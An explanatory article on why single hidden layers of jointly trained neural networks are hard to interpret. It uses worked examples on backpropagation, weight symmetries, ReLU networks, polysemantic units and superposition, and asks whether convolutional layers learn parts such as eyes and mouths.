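# Why single hidden layers of jointly trained networks are hard to interpret, and whether convolutional layers learn parts such as eyes and mouths

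## Layers, joint training and what it means for a hidden output to mean something

An artificial neural network is a chain of simple calculations, arranged in layers, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a guess at what the photograph shows. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using adjustable numbers called weights, then passes the results on. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is a deep network. People who want to know how a trained network reaches its answers often start by trying to find out what one hidden layer, or one number inside it, stands for. This approach has had mixed results. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, observed early on that "it can be hard to find a meaning to individual layers". The best-known apparent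 exception is the convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, whose layers many textbooks describe as detecting edges and then eyes and mouths.

### A small network that sorts photographs

*Convolutional Neural Network (CNN)*, a beginner's tutorial for the TensorFlow programming library, builds a network small enough to describe completely. It sorts 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs into ten classes, including cat, dog, horse, automobile and truck. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a public collection with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. After ten passes through the training photographs, the network classifies 71.6% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

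The first layer has 32 filters. Each filter is a block of 27 weights, three pixels high, three wide and three deep, with one slice each for red, green and blue. The computer places the filter over one corner of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the colour value beneath it, adds up the products and then adds another adjustable number, the bias. If the total is negative, it becomes zero. The result, max(0, w₁x₁ + … + w₂₇x₂₇ + b), is called an activation. The filter then moves one pixel along and the computer repeats the calculation. The filter fits in 30 positions across and 30 down, so each filter produces a grid of 900 activations, called its feature map.

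Apart from the learning, this is ordinary image processing, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares the operation to the Gaussian filters that smooth a picture. The term "feature map", however, implies a hypothesis about trained networks. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains the term by saying that high values typically indicate a feature that the filter has learned to recognise. "Unit" is a more neutral word. In a convolutional layer, a unit is one filter together with its responses across the image, and in the layers near the output, which have no grid, it is a single number.

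The second layer works in the same way, except that its filters slide over the 32 feature maps of the first. Each filter has 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 weights, nine for each map. A filter might add a large multiple of map 7's value at the top left and subtract a small multiple of map 19's value in the middle, so we can't tell what it detects without knowing what those maps contain. Pooling steps between the convolutional layers keep only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the grid's height and width. After the third convolutional layer, the grid is flattened into a list of 1,024 numbers, all of which feed each of 64 units. Those 64 units feed ten scores, one per class. The sizes and weight counts below are from TensorFlow's printout of the network (the counts include biases), and the last column is calculated from them.

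| Step | Output | Weights | Region of the photograph behind one activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 32 maps, 30 × 30 | 896 | 3 × 3 pixels |
| Pooling | 32 maps, 15 × 15 | 0 | 4 × 4 |
| Second convolutional layer | 64 maps, 13 × 13 | 18,496 | 8 × 8 |
| Pooling | 64 maps, 6 × 6 | 0 | 10 × 10 |
| Third convolutional layer | 64 maps, 4 × 4 | 36,928 | 18 × 18 |
| Fully connected layer | 64 numbers | 65,600 | nearly all |
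| Output | 10 scores | 650 | nearly all |

The last column gives the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect a given activation. It grows with depth because each layer gathers from several neighbouring positions of the layer below. A first-layer unit cannot detect a face because it receives input from only nine pixels, while a third-layer unit could respond to a pattern more than half as wide as the photograph. The receptive field limits what a unit can detect, and training determines what it does detect within that limit.

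Training starts from random weights. The computer takes a small batch of photographs, computes the ten scores for each, and then computes one number, the error, that measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. A calculation called backpropagation finds whether to raise or lower each of the 122,570 weights to reduce the error, and the computer adjusts all of them slightly at once. The tutorial repeats this 1,563 times per pass through the training photographs. Adjusting all layers together to reduce one error measured at the network's output is called end-to-end training.

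That error has no term for the second layer or any other hidden layer. This point is central to *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), the paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams that made the method famous. The task specifies what the output units should do but not what the hidden units should do, so the learning procedure has to determine when each hidden unit should be active. This, they wrote, "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". Sometimes what a unit represents is easy to name. In a small network that they trained on two family trees, one hidden unit mostly separated the English family from the Italian one, and another encoded a person's generation.

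### Three senses of "meaning"

Suppose someone examines a trained network and says that unit 41 of the third convolutional layer is an eye detector. (A cat's eye covers very few pixels in a 32-by-32 photograph, so assume a larger network of the same design and larger photographs.) This could mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each.

Saying that a hidden unit represents eyes should mean more than that it carries some information about eyes, because that condition is easy to meet. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability*, a survey of how philosophy, neuroscience and computer science talk about representation, that on the loosest usage any non-constant function of the data represents the data. On that usage the raw pixels represent eyes too. Alain and Bengio prove that no hidden layer holds more information about the correct label than the photograph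 itself, since each layer works only from the one before and can't add information. They illustrate this with a picture of a lion next to the same file printed as computer code. The code contains all the information in the picture, but only the picture would help someone standing near the lion.

A stronger claim is that unit 41 responds selectively, with high activations for eyes and low ones for other things. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) break this idea down for brain research in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, and their distinctions also apply to networks. A response is sensitive to a feature if one can infer the feature from the response, specific if little else makes the response vary, and invariant if it stays the same when conditions such as position and lighting change. They measure sensitivity as I(s;r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty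 about the feature s that the response r removes, and specificity as I(s;r)/H(r), the share of the response's variability that the feature accounts for.

An invented example shows how demanding these measures are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 image patches contain an eye, and unit 41 responds to 90 of those and to 90 of the other 900, mostly buttons and wheel hubs. Half of its responses are to something other than an eye, even though it responds to 90% of eyes and only 10% of everything else. Its sensitivity is 0.45 and its specificity 0.31, on scales that run to 1. The result can also mislead if the tester leaves out relevant images. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an apple variety in which the red ones tend to be ripe and the green ones are not, so a brain response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Similarly, a unit that responds to glossy dark discs will look like an eye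 unit unless the test includes other objects of that kind, such as headlamps.

Or the claim could be that the presence of an eye can be read from the layer. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier proposed by Alain and Bengio that uses a weighted sum of the layer's activations. They generally train the probe after the network is finished, with the network's own weights frozen, so that the probe cannot influence what it measures. If it predicts eyes well on new pictures, the layer holds that information in a form that a linear classifier can use. Baker and colleagues point out that a sufficiently complicated decoder could read an object's identity straight from the retina, so whether information is readable always depends on the type of decoder. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that the score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network.

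The most demanding claim is causal, that the network uses the unit for eyes. If it does, switching off unit 41 should impair tasks that depend on eyes, perhaps telling cats from dogs, but not recognizing ships. Baker and colleagues cite similar evidence for a face-selective region of the human brain, where electrical stimulation produces face-like percepts and injury impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Philosophers have applied the same requirement to language models. *Representation in large language models* (2025) recounts Harding's proposal that activations represent a property for a task only if they carry information about it and the system uses that information to perform the task.

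The three claims can come apart in several ways:

- Unit 41 responds to eyes and to nothing else, but every weight that leads from its feature map to the next layer is close to zero. It is selective, and a probe can read it. Switching it off changes nothing.
- No unit is selective for eyes, but unit 12 responds equally to eyes and wheels, and unit 30 responds to wheels alone. Subtracting the second activation from the first leaves eyes. A probe finds this at once, while a search through single units finds nothing. Whether the later layers perform the same subtraction is a further question.
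- Switching off unit 41 does real damage, but mostly to the recognition of automobiles. The tester had tried it only on photographs of animals, where it responded to eyes. On the street it responds to headlamps, and the later layers rely on it for those.

If a unit is perfectly selective for eyes, a probe can read eyes from its layer by giving that unit all the weight. It doesn't follow that the network uses this information, and the middle case shows that a probe can also read eyes from a layer with no such unit. In real networks too, information can be readable without being useful. Baker and colleagues cite a convolutional network that was trained only to name categories, but a linear decoder could recover an object's pose from its middle layers.

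Much confusion about hidden layers comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by about thirty researchers, says that a description of a component should preferably cover both what activates it and what happens downstream when it is active. Pictures of what excites a unit supply only the first.

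### Three uses of "entangled"

The word "entangled" causes a similar problem. Baker and colleagues note that its opposite, "disentanglement", means different things in different papers, and at least three of those meanings are relevant to hidden layers.

Layer entanglement means that what a layer computes, and what its output is useful for, depend on the weights of the other layers. The recipe in the second layer of the tutorial network is a small example. If maps 7 and 19 in the layer below are swapped, the second layer computes something different, although its own weights haven't changed. During training, the lower layers also depend on the upper ones, because the error signal reaches them only through those layers. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) demonstrates this by stacking extra trainable modules on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With three modules, one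 run in ten succeeded. With four, learning failed entirely, even in the first layer, which is closest to the image. The paper's explanation is that, without a lucky starting point, no component can expect a meaningful direction for improvement until others are reasonably well trained. Layer-wise training avoids this problem by giving each layer its own target and sending no error signal down from later layers. The experiment tests only whether networks learn, and a network that learns well can still be hard to interpret.

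Chindemi and Grewe (2026), in *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*, describe a related idea, weight entanglement. If recognising an object and predicting its motion depend on overlapping sets of weights, nobody can repair one function without risking the other. They compare this to an electric motor in which every part contributes to every job, so that no worn part can be replaced by itself. They distinguish weight entanglement from the question of whether activations are interpretable. A network could have a readable hidden code and still have no identifiable set of weights behind each of its abilities.

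"Entangled" can also describe a single unit that responds to several unrelated things, such as eyes and wheel hubs. Such a unit is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to one nameable thing is called monosemantic. One proposed cause of polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. Polysemanticity differs from layer entanglement, and neither obviously requires the other. Even if every unit in a layer were monosemantic, the units' effect on the network's output would still depend on the next layer.

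Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, call a layer entangled when images of different classes lie close together in it. Their measure is based on how likely an image is to share a class with a randomly picked neighbour, where nearer neighbours are more likely to be picked. They tracked it in the last block of layers of a ResNet, a deep type of convolutional network, on the same CIFAR-10 photographs that the tutorial uses. The classes separated steadily in the block's output layer. In the layers below, entanglement fell sharply at first and then rose as training went on, which they take as a sign that those layers were learning features that several classes share. Rewarding entanglement in the hidden layers during training raised average test accuracy slightly, from 89.7% to 89.9% over 100 runs.

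So class entanglement in a middle layer is neither a defect nor evidence against nameable parts. Even a layer of accurate eye detectors would place cats, dogs and horses close together, because they all have eyes.

### The two questions

The output of a single layer or unit in a jointly trained network often lacks a clear meaning. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that neither units nor layers are the natural pieces to divide a network into, since single units respond to several types of feature and some representations seem to span several layers. Joint training is an obvious possible cause, but a unit might also be polysemantic because the layer has too few units, however the network was trained.

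Convolutional layers may still learn semantic parts, the regions of an object that people name, such as an eye, a mouth or a wheel. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that filters in the higher layers "are not yet trained for eyes and mouths" before training, and that they take on that task during training. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* also describes a hierarchy of detectors, but says only that networks trained to recognise objects "often" develop one. *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) makes a weaker claim, describing edges in the lower layers and "increasingly complex structures" in the deeper ones. A network could classify animals very well using complex structures that aren't semantic parts, such as a patch of fur with a dark spot in it or a combination of textures that no language has a word for.

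## How training ties the layers together and leaves hidden outputs undetermined

The backpropagation calculation shows that the layers depend closely on one another during training. It also shows that the error leaves much about a hidden layer undetermined, including whether any of its units represents an eye or a mouth.

### What one layer's gradient contains

Backpropagation computes each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as the weight increases. A weight with a negative gradient should rise. A network with one unit per layer and three weights can show what goes into a gradient. The input x produces a first hidden output h₁ = f(w₁x), then a second, h₂ = f(w₂h₁), and finally the network's output, y = w₃h₂. The function f is ReLU, the rule from the tutorial network that replaces negative totals with zero. The error is the squared distance between y and a target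 t, so E = (y − t)².

Rumelhart and colleagues worked backwards from the error with the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the rates of change along a path. Here f′ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. The three gradients are:

- for w₃: 2(y − t) × h₂
- for w₂: 2(y − t) × w₃ × f′(w₂h₁) × h₁
- for w₁: 2(y − t) × w₃ × f′(w₂h₁) × w₂ × f′(w₁x) × x

The gradient for w₂ contains h₁, which comes from the layer below, and w₃, the weight above. If w₃ is zero, the gradient is zero for both hidden layers. If w₃ changes sign while the error at the output stays the same, the gradient for w₂ also changes sign, and an adjustment that would have reduced the error now increases it. The formula doesn't measure whether h₁ describes the input well on its own.

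In a wider network, each unit feeds many units above it, and the gradient calculation sums the contributions of all those connections. The gradient for one weight in the tutorial network's first layer therefore depends on the weights of all four later layers.

### Two weights and one target

A network with two weights and no ReLU can show what happens when both layers change at once. Its output is w₂ × w₁ × x. With x = 1 and starting weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, the output is 2. The target is 6.

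The gradient for w₁ is 2 × (2 − 6) × 1 = −8, and the gradient for w₂ is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.05, w₁ rises by 0.4 to 2.4 and w₂ rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The output is now 4.32, an improvement of 2.32. Changing only w₁ would have raised the output by 0.4, and changing only w₂ would have raised it by 1.6. Together, these account for 2.0 of the improvement. The other 0.32 is the product of the two changes, 0.4 × 0.8, and we can't credit it to either layer alone.

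*Deep Learning* (2016), a textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, covers the general case in its chapter *Optimization for Training Deep Models*. The gradient gives the right direction for changing each layer if the other layers stay fixed, but training updates all the layers at once. In a chain of l layers with output x·w₁·w₂·…·w_l, the interaction between the first two updates is multiplied by all the remaining weights. With ten further layers, that factor is about 0.001 if their weights are all 0.5 and about 58 if they are all 1.5, so the interaction between the same two small updates can be negligible in one network and severely harmful in another.

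Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, measured how much interactions between layers affect the speed of training. They trained a language model with 150 million weights until it reached a set error, using very large batches of text. Their most thorough method, which accounts for curvature (how the gradients change as the weights change) across the whole network, needed 54 steps. A version that computed the best correction for each layer as if the others were fixed needed 78, and SOAP, a strong existing method, needed 292. Ignoring the interactions between layers therefore added 24 steps, much less than the difference between either version and SOAP.

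The layers still depend on each other, because the layer-by-layer version computes each correction from the error at the output, with the current weights of every other layer in place. In the two-weight network, the ideal w₁ is 6 if w₂ stays at 1, and the ideal w₂ is 3 if w₁ stays at 2. Making both corrections in full gives an output of 18, three times the target. Making about 37% of each correction gives the target, 6. Abreu and colleagues likewise merged the separate corrections and searched for a suitable fraction of the combined step, and they had to allow smaller fractions than the whole-network method needed.

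### Layers as moving targets

When w₁ rises from 2 to 2.4, an input that used to give the second layer 2 now gives it 2.4. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, argued that this slows training, because each layer has to keep readjusting as the layers below change its inputs. They called the effect internal covariate shift. Their remedy, batch normalization, subtracts the mean from each unit's values over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. Two adjustable numbers then set a new scale and offset. An image classifier trained this way matched its original accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps.

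Batch normalization works, but later evidence has weakened the explanation that it does so by stabilizing the inputs to each layer. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, trained a standard convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs with and without batch normalization. In a third version, they added random noise after each normalization and changed the noise's mean and spread at every step, which made the inputs to each layer less stable than in the plain network. This version trained almost as well as the one with normalization alone and much better than the plain one. Adding the same amount of noise to the plain network stopped it from learning at all.

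Santurkar and colleagues also defined the shift in a way closer to the mathematics of training. For each layer, they compared the gradient before and after updating all the layers below it. In the two-weight network, the gradient for w₂ is −16 before the update to w₁ and −17.28 after it, so the shift is 1.28. By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had more shift than networks without it, but still trained better. In a 25-layer network without ReLU, the version without batch normalization had almost no shift, while in the normalized version the gradients before and after were almost uncorrelated. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the benefit instead to a smoother relation between weights and error, which makes a gradient a better guide over a longer step.

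Layers do change one another's inputs during training, but there is little evidence that this is why training is slow. It also can't explain why a finished network is hard to interpret, because the layers stop changing once training ends, and it is still just as hard to say what a hidden layer's output represents.

Joint training can still fail because of the way modules interact. Tobias Glasmachers, whose stacked-module experiment on handwritten digits is described above, began *Limits of End-to-End Learning* with a simpler task. A module with 94 weights receives one of ten numbers, passes it through four units and has to return the same number. A single module learned this easily. Each extra module in the chain made training take roughly ten times as long, and with five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

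Only the chain as a whole has to return the original number. With two modules, the first could turn every 3 into a 7 and every 7 into a 2, as long as the second reversed the changes. There are 3,628,800 such relabellings, counting the one that changes nothing, and all of them give the same final output. A person who looked at the signal between the modules would usually not find the original numbers.

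Glasmachers then trained two modules together. One was meant to learn how a robot's moves change its position on a grid, and the other to plan five moves towards a goal. They succeeded in 47 runs out of 100. In the other 53, the robot only turned on the spot, which avoided penalties. Each module learned its job without difficulty when trained separately. Glasmachers concludes that a designer can suggest a role for a module, but nothing in joint training makes the module learn it. He calls his examples somewhat contrived, and convolutional networks with many more layers train reliably, so the failures are poor evidence of how often joint training goes wrong. His point about roles doesn't depend on the failures, because it also applies to a network that learns its task perfectly.

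### Same function, different hidden outputs

In the two-weight network, any two weights whose product is 6 give zero error, such as 2 and 3, or 0.01 and 600. The hidden output for x = 1 is w₁, so it can be any number except zero and the network can still have zero error. The starting weights and the training method determine its value after training.

Suppose the steps are extremely small, an idealisation called gradient flow. Then w₁ changes at the rate −2(y − 6)w₂ and w₂ changes at the rate −2(y − 6)w₁. So w₁² and w₂² both change at the rate −4(y − 6)w₁w₂, and the difference w₁² − w₂² stays the same throughout training. If the weights start at 2 and 1, the difference is 3, and the only positive pair with that difference and a product of 6 is about 2.77 and 2.16. If they start at 1 and 2, they end at about 2.16 and 2.77. Both networks multiply their input by 6, but the hidden output of one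 is 28% larger than that of the other.

The table gives the result for several training methods. All its values follow from the formulas above.

| Start (w₁, w₂) | Training method | Final w₁, the hidden output | Final w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | Extremely small steps | 2.77 | 2.16 |
| 1, 2 | Extremely small steps | 2.16 | 2.77 |
| 2, 1 | Steps of 0.05 | 2.71 | 2.21 |
| 2, 1 | Separate corrections, 37% of the way | 3.46 | 1.73 |
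| 2, 1 | Extremely small steps with very slight weight decay | 2.45 | 2.45 |

Layers from different rows don't work together. If we put the second layer of row two's network on top of the first layer of row one's, the output is 2.77 × 2.77, or about 7.7, even though both original networks were exactly right. Researchers have frozen layers and tried similar swaps in full-sized networks.

Du, Hu and Lee proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) that the conservation law in this example holds for every hidden unit of a fully connected network, with or without ReLU. Under gradient flow, the sum of the squares of a unit's incoming weights minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights keeps its initial value. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives the version for whole layers, where the difference between the total squared weights of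 neighbouring layers stays constant. According to *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023), training conserves no independent quantities beyond those in the known laws of this kind. Real training takes finite steps, so it preserves the difference only roughly, as the third row of the table shows.

Weight decay, in the last row, is a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It gradually makes the two weights equal. Rumelhart and colleagues used it in their family-tree network, reducing every weight by 0.2% after each change. This made the weights easier to interpret, because a weight that keeps its size despite the decay must be helping to reduce the error. The training that produced their readable units therefore favored small weights, which was not part of the task.

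### Mixing the units of a layer

When a layer has several units, the error leaves much more than the scale of their outputs undetermined. If two layers have weight matrices W₁ and W₂ with no ReLU between them, the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. If G is any matrix with an inverse G⁻¹, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ changes the hidden output from W₁x to GW₁x. The final output is now (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x, which still equals W₂W₁x for every input because G⁻¹ undoes G.

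A hidden layer might have one unit for eyes and one for mouths, with a later unit that computes a face score of 3 × eye + 1 × mouth. If G rotates the two hidden outputs by 45 degrees, the new hidden units compute (eye − mouth)/√2 and (eye + mouth)/√2, and the later unit's weights change from 3 and 1 to 1.41 and 2.83.

| Photograph shows | Eye and mouth units | Difference and sum units | Face score | Face score with ReLU after the mixing |
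|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eye only | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 3 | 3 |
| A mouth only | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 4 | 4 |

Without ReLU, the two networks give identical face scores, so measuring their accuracy cannot distinguish them. Someone inspecting single units would find an eye detector and a mouth detector in one network. In the other network, they would find one unit that responds equally to eyes and mouths and a second that outputs zero when a photograph shows both.

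In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out all the hidden outputs that a two-layer network without ReLU can have while solving a given task, and the set is very large. For a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, they chose weights that solve it perfectly and whose hidden activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. When they changed the weights at random, moving only among perfect solutions, the output stayed the same, but a linear decoder trained on the original hidden activations soon stopped working.

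Braun and colleagues show that robustness to noise in the weights or a preference for small weights narrows the choice of hidden outputs, while good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the input do not. Robustness to weight noise and a preference for small weights each fix how similar the layer's responses to any two training inputs must be. But a rotation leaves all those similarities unchanged, along with the total squared weight. In the face example, 3² + 1² and 1.41² + 2.83² both come to 10. Weight decay therefore doesn't determine whether the hidden units form an eye-and-mouth pair or a sum-and-difference pair, though it did determine the hidden output when there was only one hidden unit.

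Reducing the error doesn't require hidden units to be meaningful, so high accuracy is no evidence that they are. But training produces one of the equivalent networks, and that network may happen to be readable, as the family-tree network was.

### What ReLU rules out

Most convolutional networks apply ReLU or a similar function to each unit separately after each layer, which removes most of the freedom to mix units. In the last column of the table, a photograph with only a mouth gives the difference unit a value of −0.71. ReLU changes this to zero, so the face score is 2 instead of 1. No other pair of outgoing weights gives the correct score for all three photographs.

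*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes two kinds of change that never alter the network's output. We can reorder the units of a layer, as long as their connections move with them. We can also multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) shows that a fully connected layer of d units therefore has d independent scales and d! orderings. The same reasoning applies to whole feature maps, because the pooling steps between them only select the largest values. If we count each feature map as one unit, the tutorial network has 224 hidden units, so it has 224 free scales and more than 10³⁰² orderings.

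Rescaling or reordering units doesn't change what each one responds to. An eye detector is still an eye detector if its output is three times as large and it moves from position 41 to position 7. The argument from mixing is therefore much weaker for single units in ReLU networks. If one unit responds to eyes alone, that may be a real property of the function the network computes, so we can't dismiss it as an arbitrary choice of axes.

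*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that, for a broad class of architectures, a substantial region of possible weight settings allows only reordering and rescaling of units without changing the function, while other settings allow further changes. Spare units are one source of this extra freedom. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), Theiss, Saxe and colleagues analysed networks with one hidden layer that is wider than necessary. They found that the known ways of changing the weights without changing the function affect the hidden activations through only three operations and their reverses: adding a unit's response, duplicating it and rescaling it.

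An added unit can respond to anything, as long as its outgoing weights are zero or other units cancel its effect. With enough added units, even the overall pattern of a layer's responses becomes uninformative. Neuroscientists often describe this pattern by how similarly the layer responds to each pair of images, and compare it with the same measurements from a brain or another network. For ten typical photographs, 44 units more than the minimum can bring the correlation with any chosen pattern arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 without changing the function the network computes. Theiss and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest possible weights leaves only one possible pattern.

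But the original units can't all disappear. A ReLU unit's output stays at zero until its total input becomes positive, then rises in a straight line. The output of a network with one hidden layer is therefore made of flat pieces joined along creases, and each crease lies where some hidden unit switches on. Every equivalent network that these operations can produce must keep at least one unit that switches on or off at each crease. No unit in a network without ReLU has to be kept in this way. The result covers a single hidden layer, and Theiss and colleagues don't claim to have found every way of computing the same function.

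Training data also constrain a network less than a fixed function does, because the network only has to give good answers on the examples. In the same work, networks with two hidden ReLU units learned XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. From random starting weights, training produced six different solutions in two families. All six solved the task, but the two families computed different functions of the inputs, and their patterns of hidden responses were almost unrelated. Braun and colleagues took a network of 1,024 hidden ReLU units that classifies handwritten digits and changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 digits, displayed as an image, looked like two elephants. The predicted label of every training digit stayed the same. They searched for those weights deliberately, and ordinary training would be very unlikely to find them.

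Single units can therefore be special in a ReLU network without necessarily matching anything people can name. A unit's crease may separate photographs with an eye from photographs without one, or it may follow some mixture of brightness and texture that also divides photographs of wheels and buttons. Which case is common depends on what networks learn in practice, and researchers who have counted part detectors in convolutional networks disagree about how special single units are.

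## Why one unit can respond to several unrelated things

Some units in trained image classifiers respond to things with no obvious connection. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, a convolutional network. One unit responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. A unit in an older network, InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

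ReLU removes most of the freedom to mix units, so that freedom doesn't explain these cases well. Another possible reason is superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has units. Some units would then have to respond to several features even if every other layer were fixed.

### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units but needs to represent eyes, wheels and leaves. If we plot the output of unit 1 on one axis and the output of unit 2 on the other, each feature can have its own direction, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The two units then compute:

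- unit 1 = 1 × eye − 0.5 × wheel − 0.5 × leaf
- unit 2 = 0 × eye + 0.866 × wheel − 0.866 × leaf

The next layer can use the same weights to recover the features. For example, it can recover the wheel feature by computing ReLU(−0.5 × unit 1 + 0.866 × unit 2).

| Present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Eye, wheel and leaf as read by the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Wheel | −0.5 | 0.866 | 0, 1, 0 |
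| Leaf | −0.5 | −0.866 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Eye and wheel | 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only a wheel is present, the three readings before ReLU are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. ReLU turns the two negative values into zeros, which leaves exactly the right answer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, shows that this works for a single feature of any strength. Two features together weaken each other's readings to 0.5. All three together give the same readings as an empty image, and no later layer can correct that error.

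Someone who looks only at unit 1 and sees −0.5 can't tell whether the image contains a wheel or a leaf. The layer contains that information, but recovering it requires both units.

In the rotated eye-and-mouth example, the units were also polysemantic, but the two features lay at right angles, so rotating them back would give each its own unit. No rotation can do this for three features when there are only two units. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of the features rather than by how single units respond. The directions must overlap, and a decoder must still be able to recover the features to a stated accuracy.

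### When sharing is worth the errors

An even smaller example shows why training might produce a shared unit. Suppose only one unit is available to represent both eyes and wheels, each present independently with probability p. If the unit represents only eyes, the network misses every wheel. Alternatively, eyes could raise the unit's output by 1 and wheels could lower it by 1, so that the next layer can treat a positive value as an eye and a negative value as a wheel. This fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p².

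Suppose errors about eyes have an importance of 1 and errors about wheels have an importance of I, which is at most 1. Ignoring wheels gives an average weighted error of I × p, and sharing gives (1 + I) × p². Sharing is therefore better when p is less than I/(1 + I).

| Probability of each feature | Importance of wheels | Cost of ignoring wheels | Cost of sharing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
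| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.72 | Ignore wheels |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | Share |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.044 | Ignore wheels |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00275 | Share |

Shi and colleagues point out that when features are equally important, a linear probe on the shared unit can account for only half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU accounts for nearly all of it when the features are rare. A poor linear-probe score therefore doesn't prove that a feature is missing from a layer.

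In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether training finds such arrangements. They invented the features so that they knew exactly what the network should represent. In each example, a feature was zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then reconstructed it approximately as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training adjusted the weights W and the biases b to reduce the sum of I × (x − x′)² over all features, where I is a feature's importance. For example, a floppy-ear detector would have high importance in a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

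When features were common, a network with five features and only two dimensions to store them in gave the two most important features directions at right angles and did not store the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, a network stored only as many features as it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

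Elhage and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between the benefit of representing a feature and the interference it causes. When only one feature is active, interference that pushes the other readings below zero is harmless because ReLU removes it. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference. In larger tests with 20 features and room for five, the less important features started sharing space first, and the most important ones did so only when features were very rare.

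*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a related model and finds that many features get either a full dimension or none, depending on their importance. It also finds that features of middling importance share dimensions in that model only if their values are spiky enough, meaning mostly near zero with occasional large values.

Which features share a unit also depends on whether they occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that the network tends to place features that always occur together at right angles, so that they don't interfere. If there isn't enough room, it puts them side by side, and it may merge them into a single direction. It tends to give opposite directions to features that never occur together. If image classifiers behave the same way, an eye is more likely to share a unit with a wheel than with a mouth, while an eye and a mouth might merge into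 a single feature that people would call a face.

### From toy models to working layers

Unlike a convolutional layer, the toy layer has no ReLU on its hidden units, so a feature with its own dimension needn't line up with any single unit. The toy layer also only stores features, while a real hidden layer computes new ones. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

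Shi and colleagues describe a closer test by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim. A network with 50 hidden ReLU units had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 rarely active features. Trained on squared error, it handled half of the features and ignored the rest. Trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it spread each feature over five to seven units, and each unit served 10 to 12 features. So whether a shortage of units makes them polysemantic depends partly on how heavily the training error penalises ignoring a feature.

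*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) examines compression in a small language model trained on children's stories. The researchers built its layers with 8,192 units, of which only eight could be active at a time, and most of the units they examined responded to a clear subject, such as loud noises. They then trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary units to imitate one of these layers. Each ordinary unit drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original units. One combined words for body parts with expressions of time. The imitation was reasonably accurate, so this is good evidence that compression can produce polysemantic units. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training produces them for the same reason, because the researchers imposed the compression.

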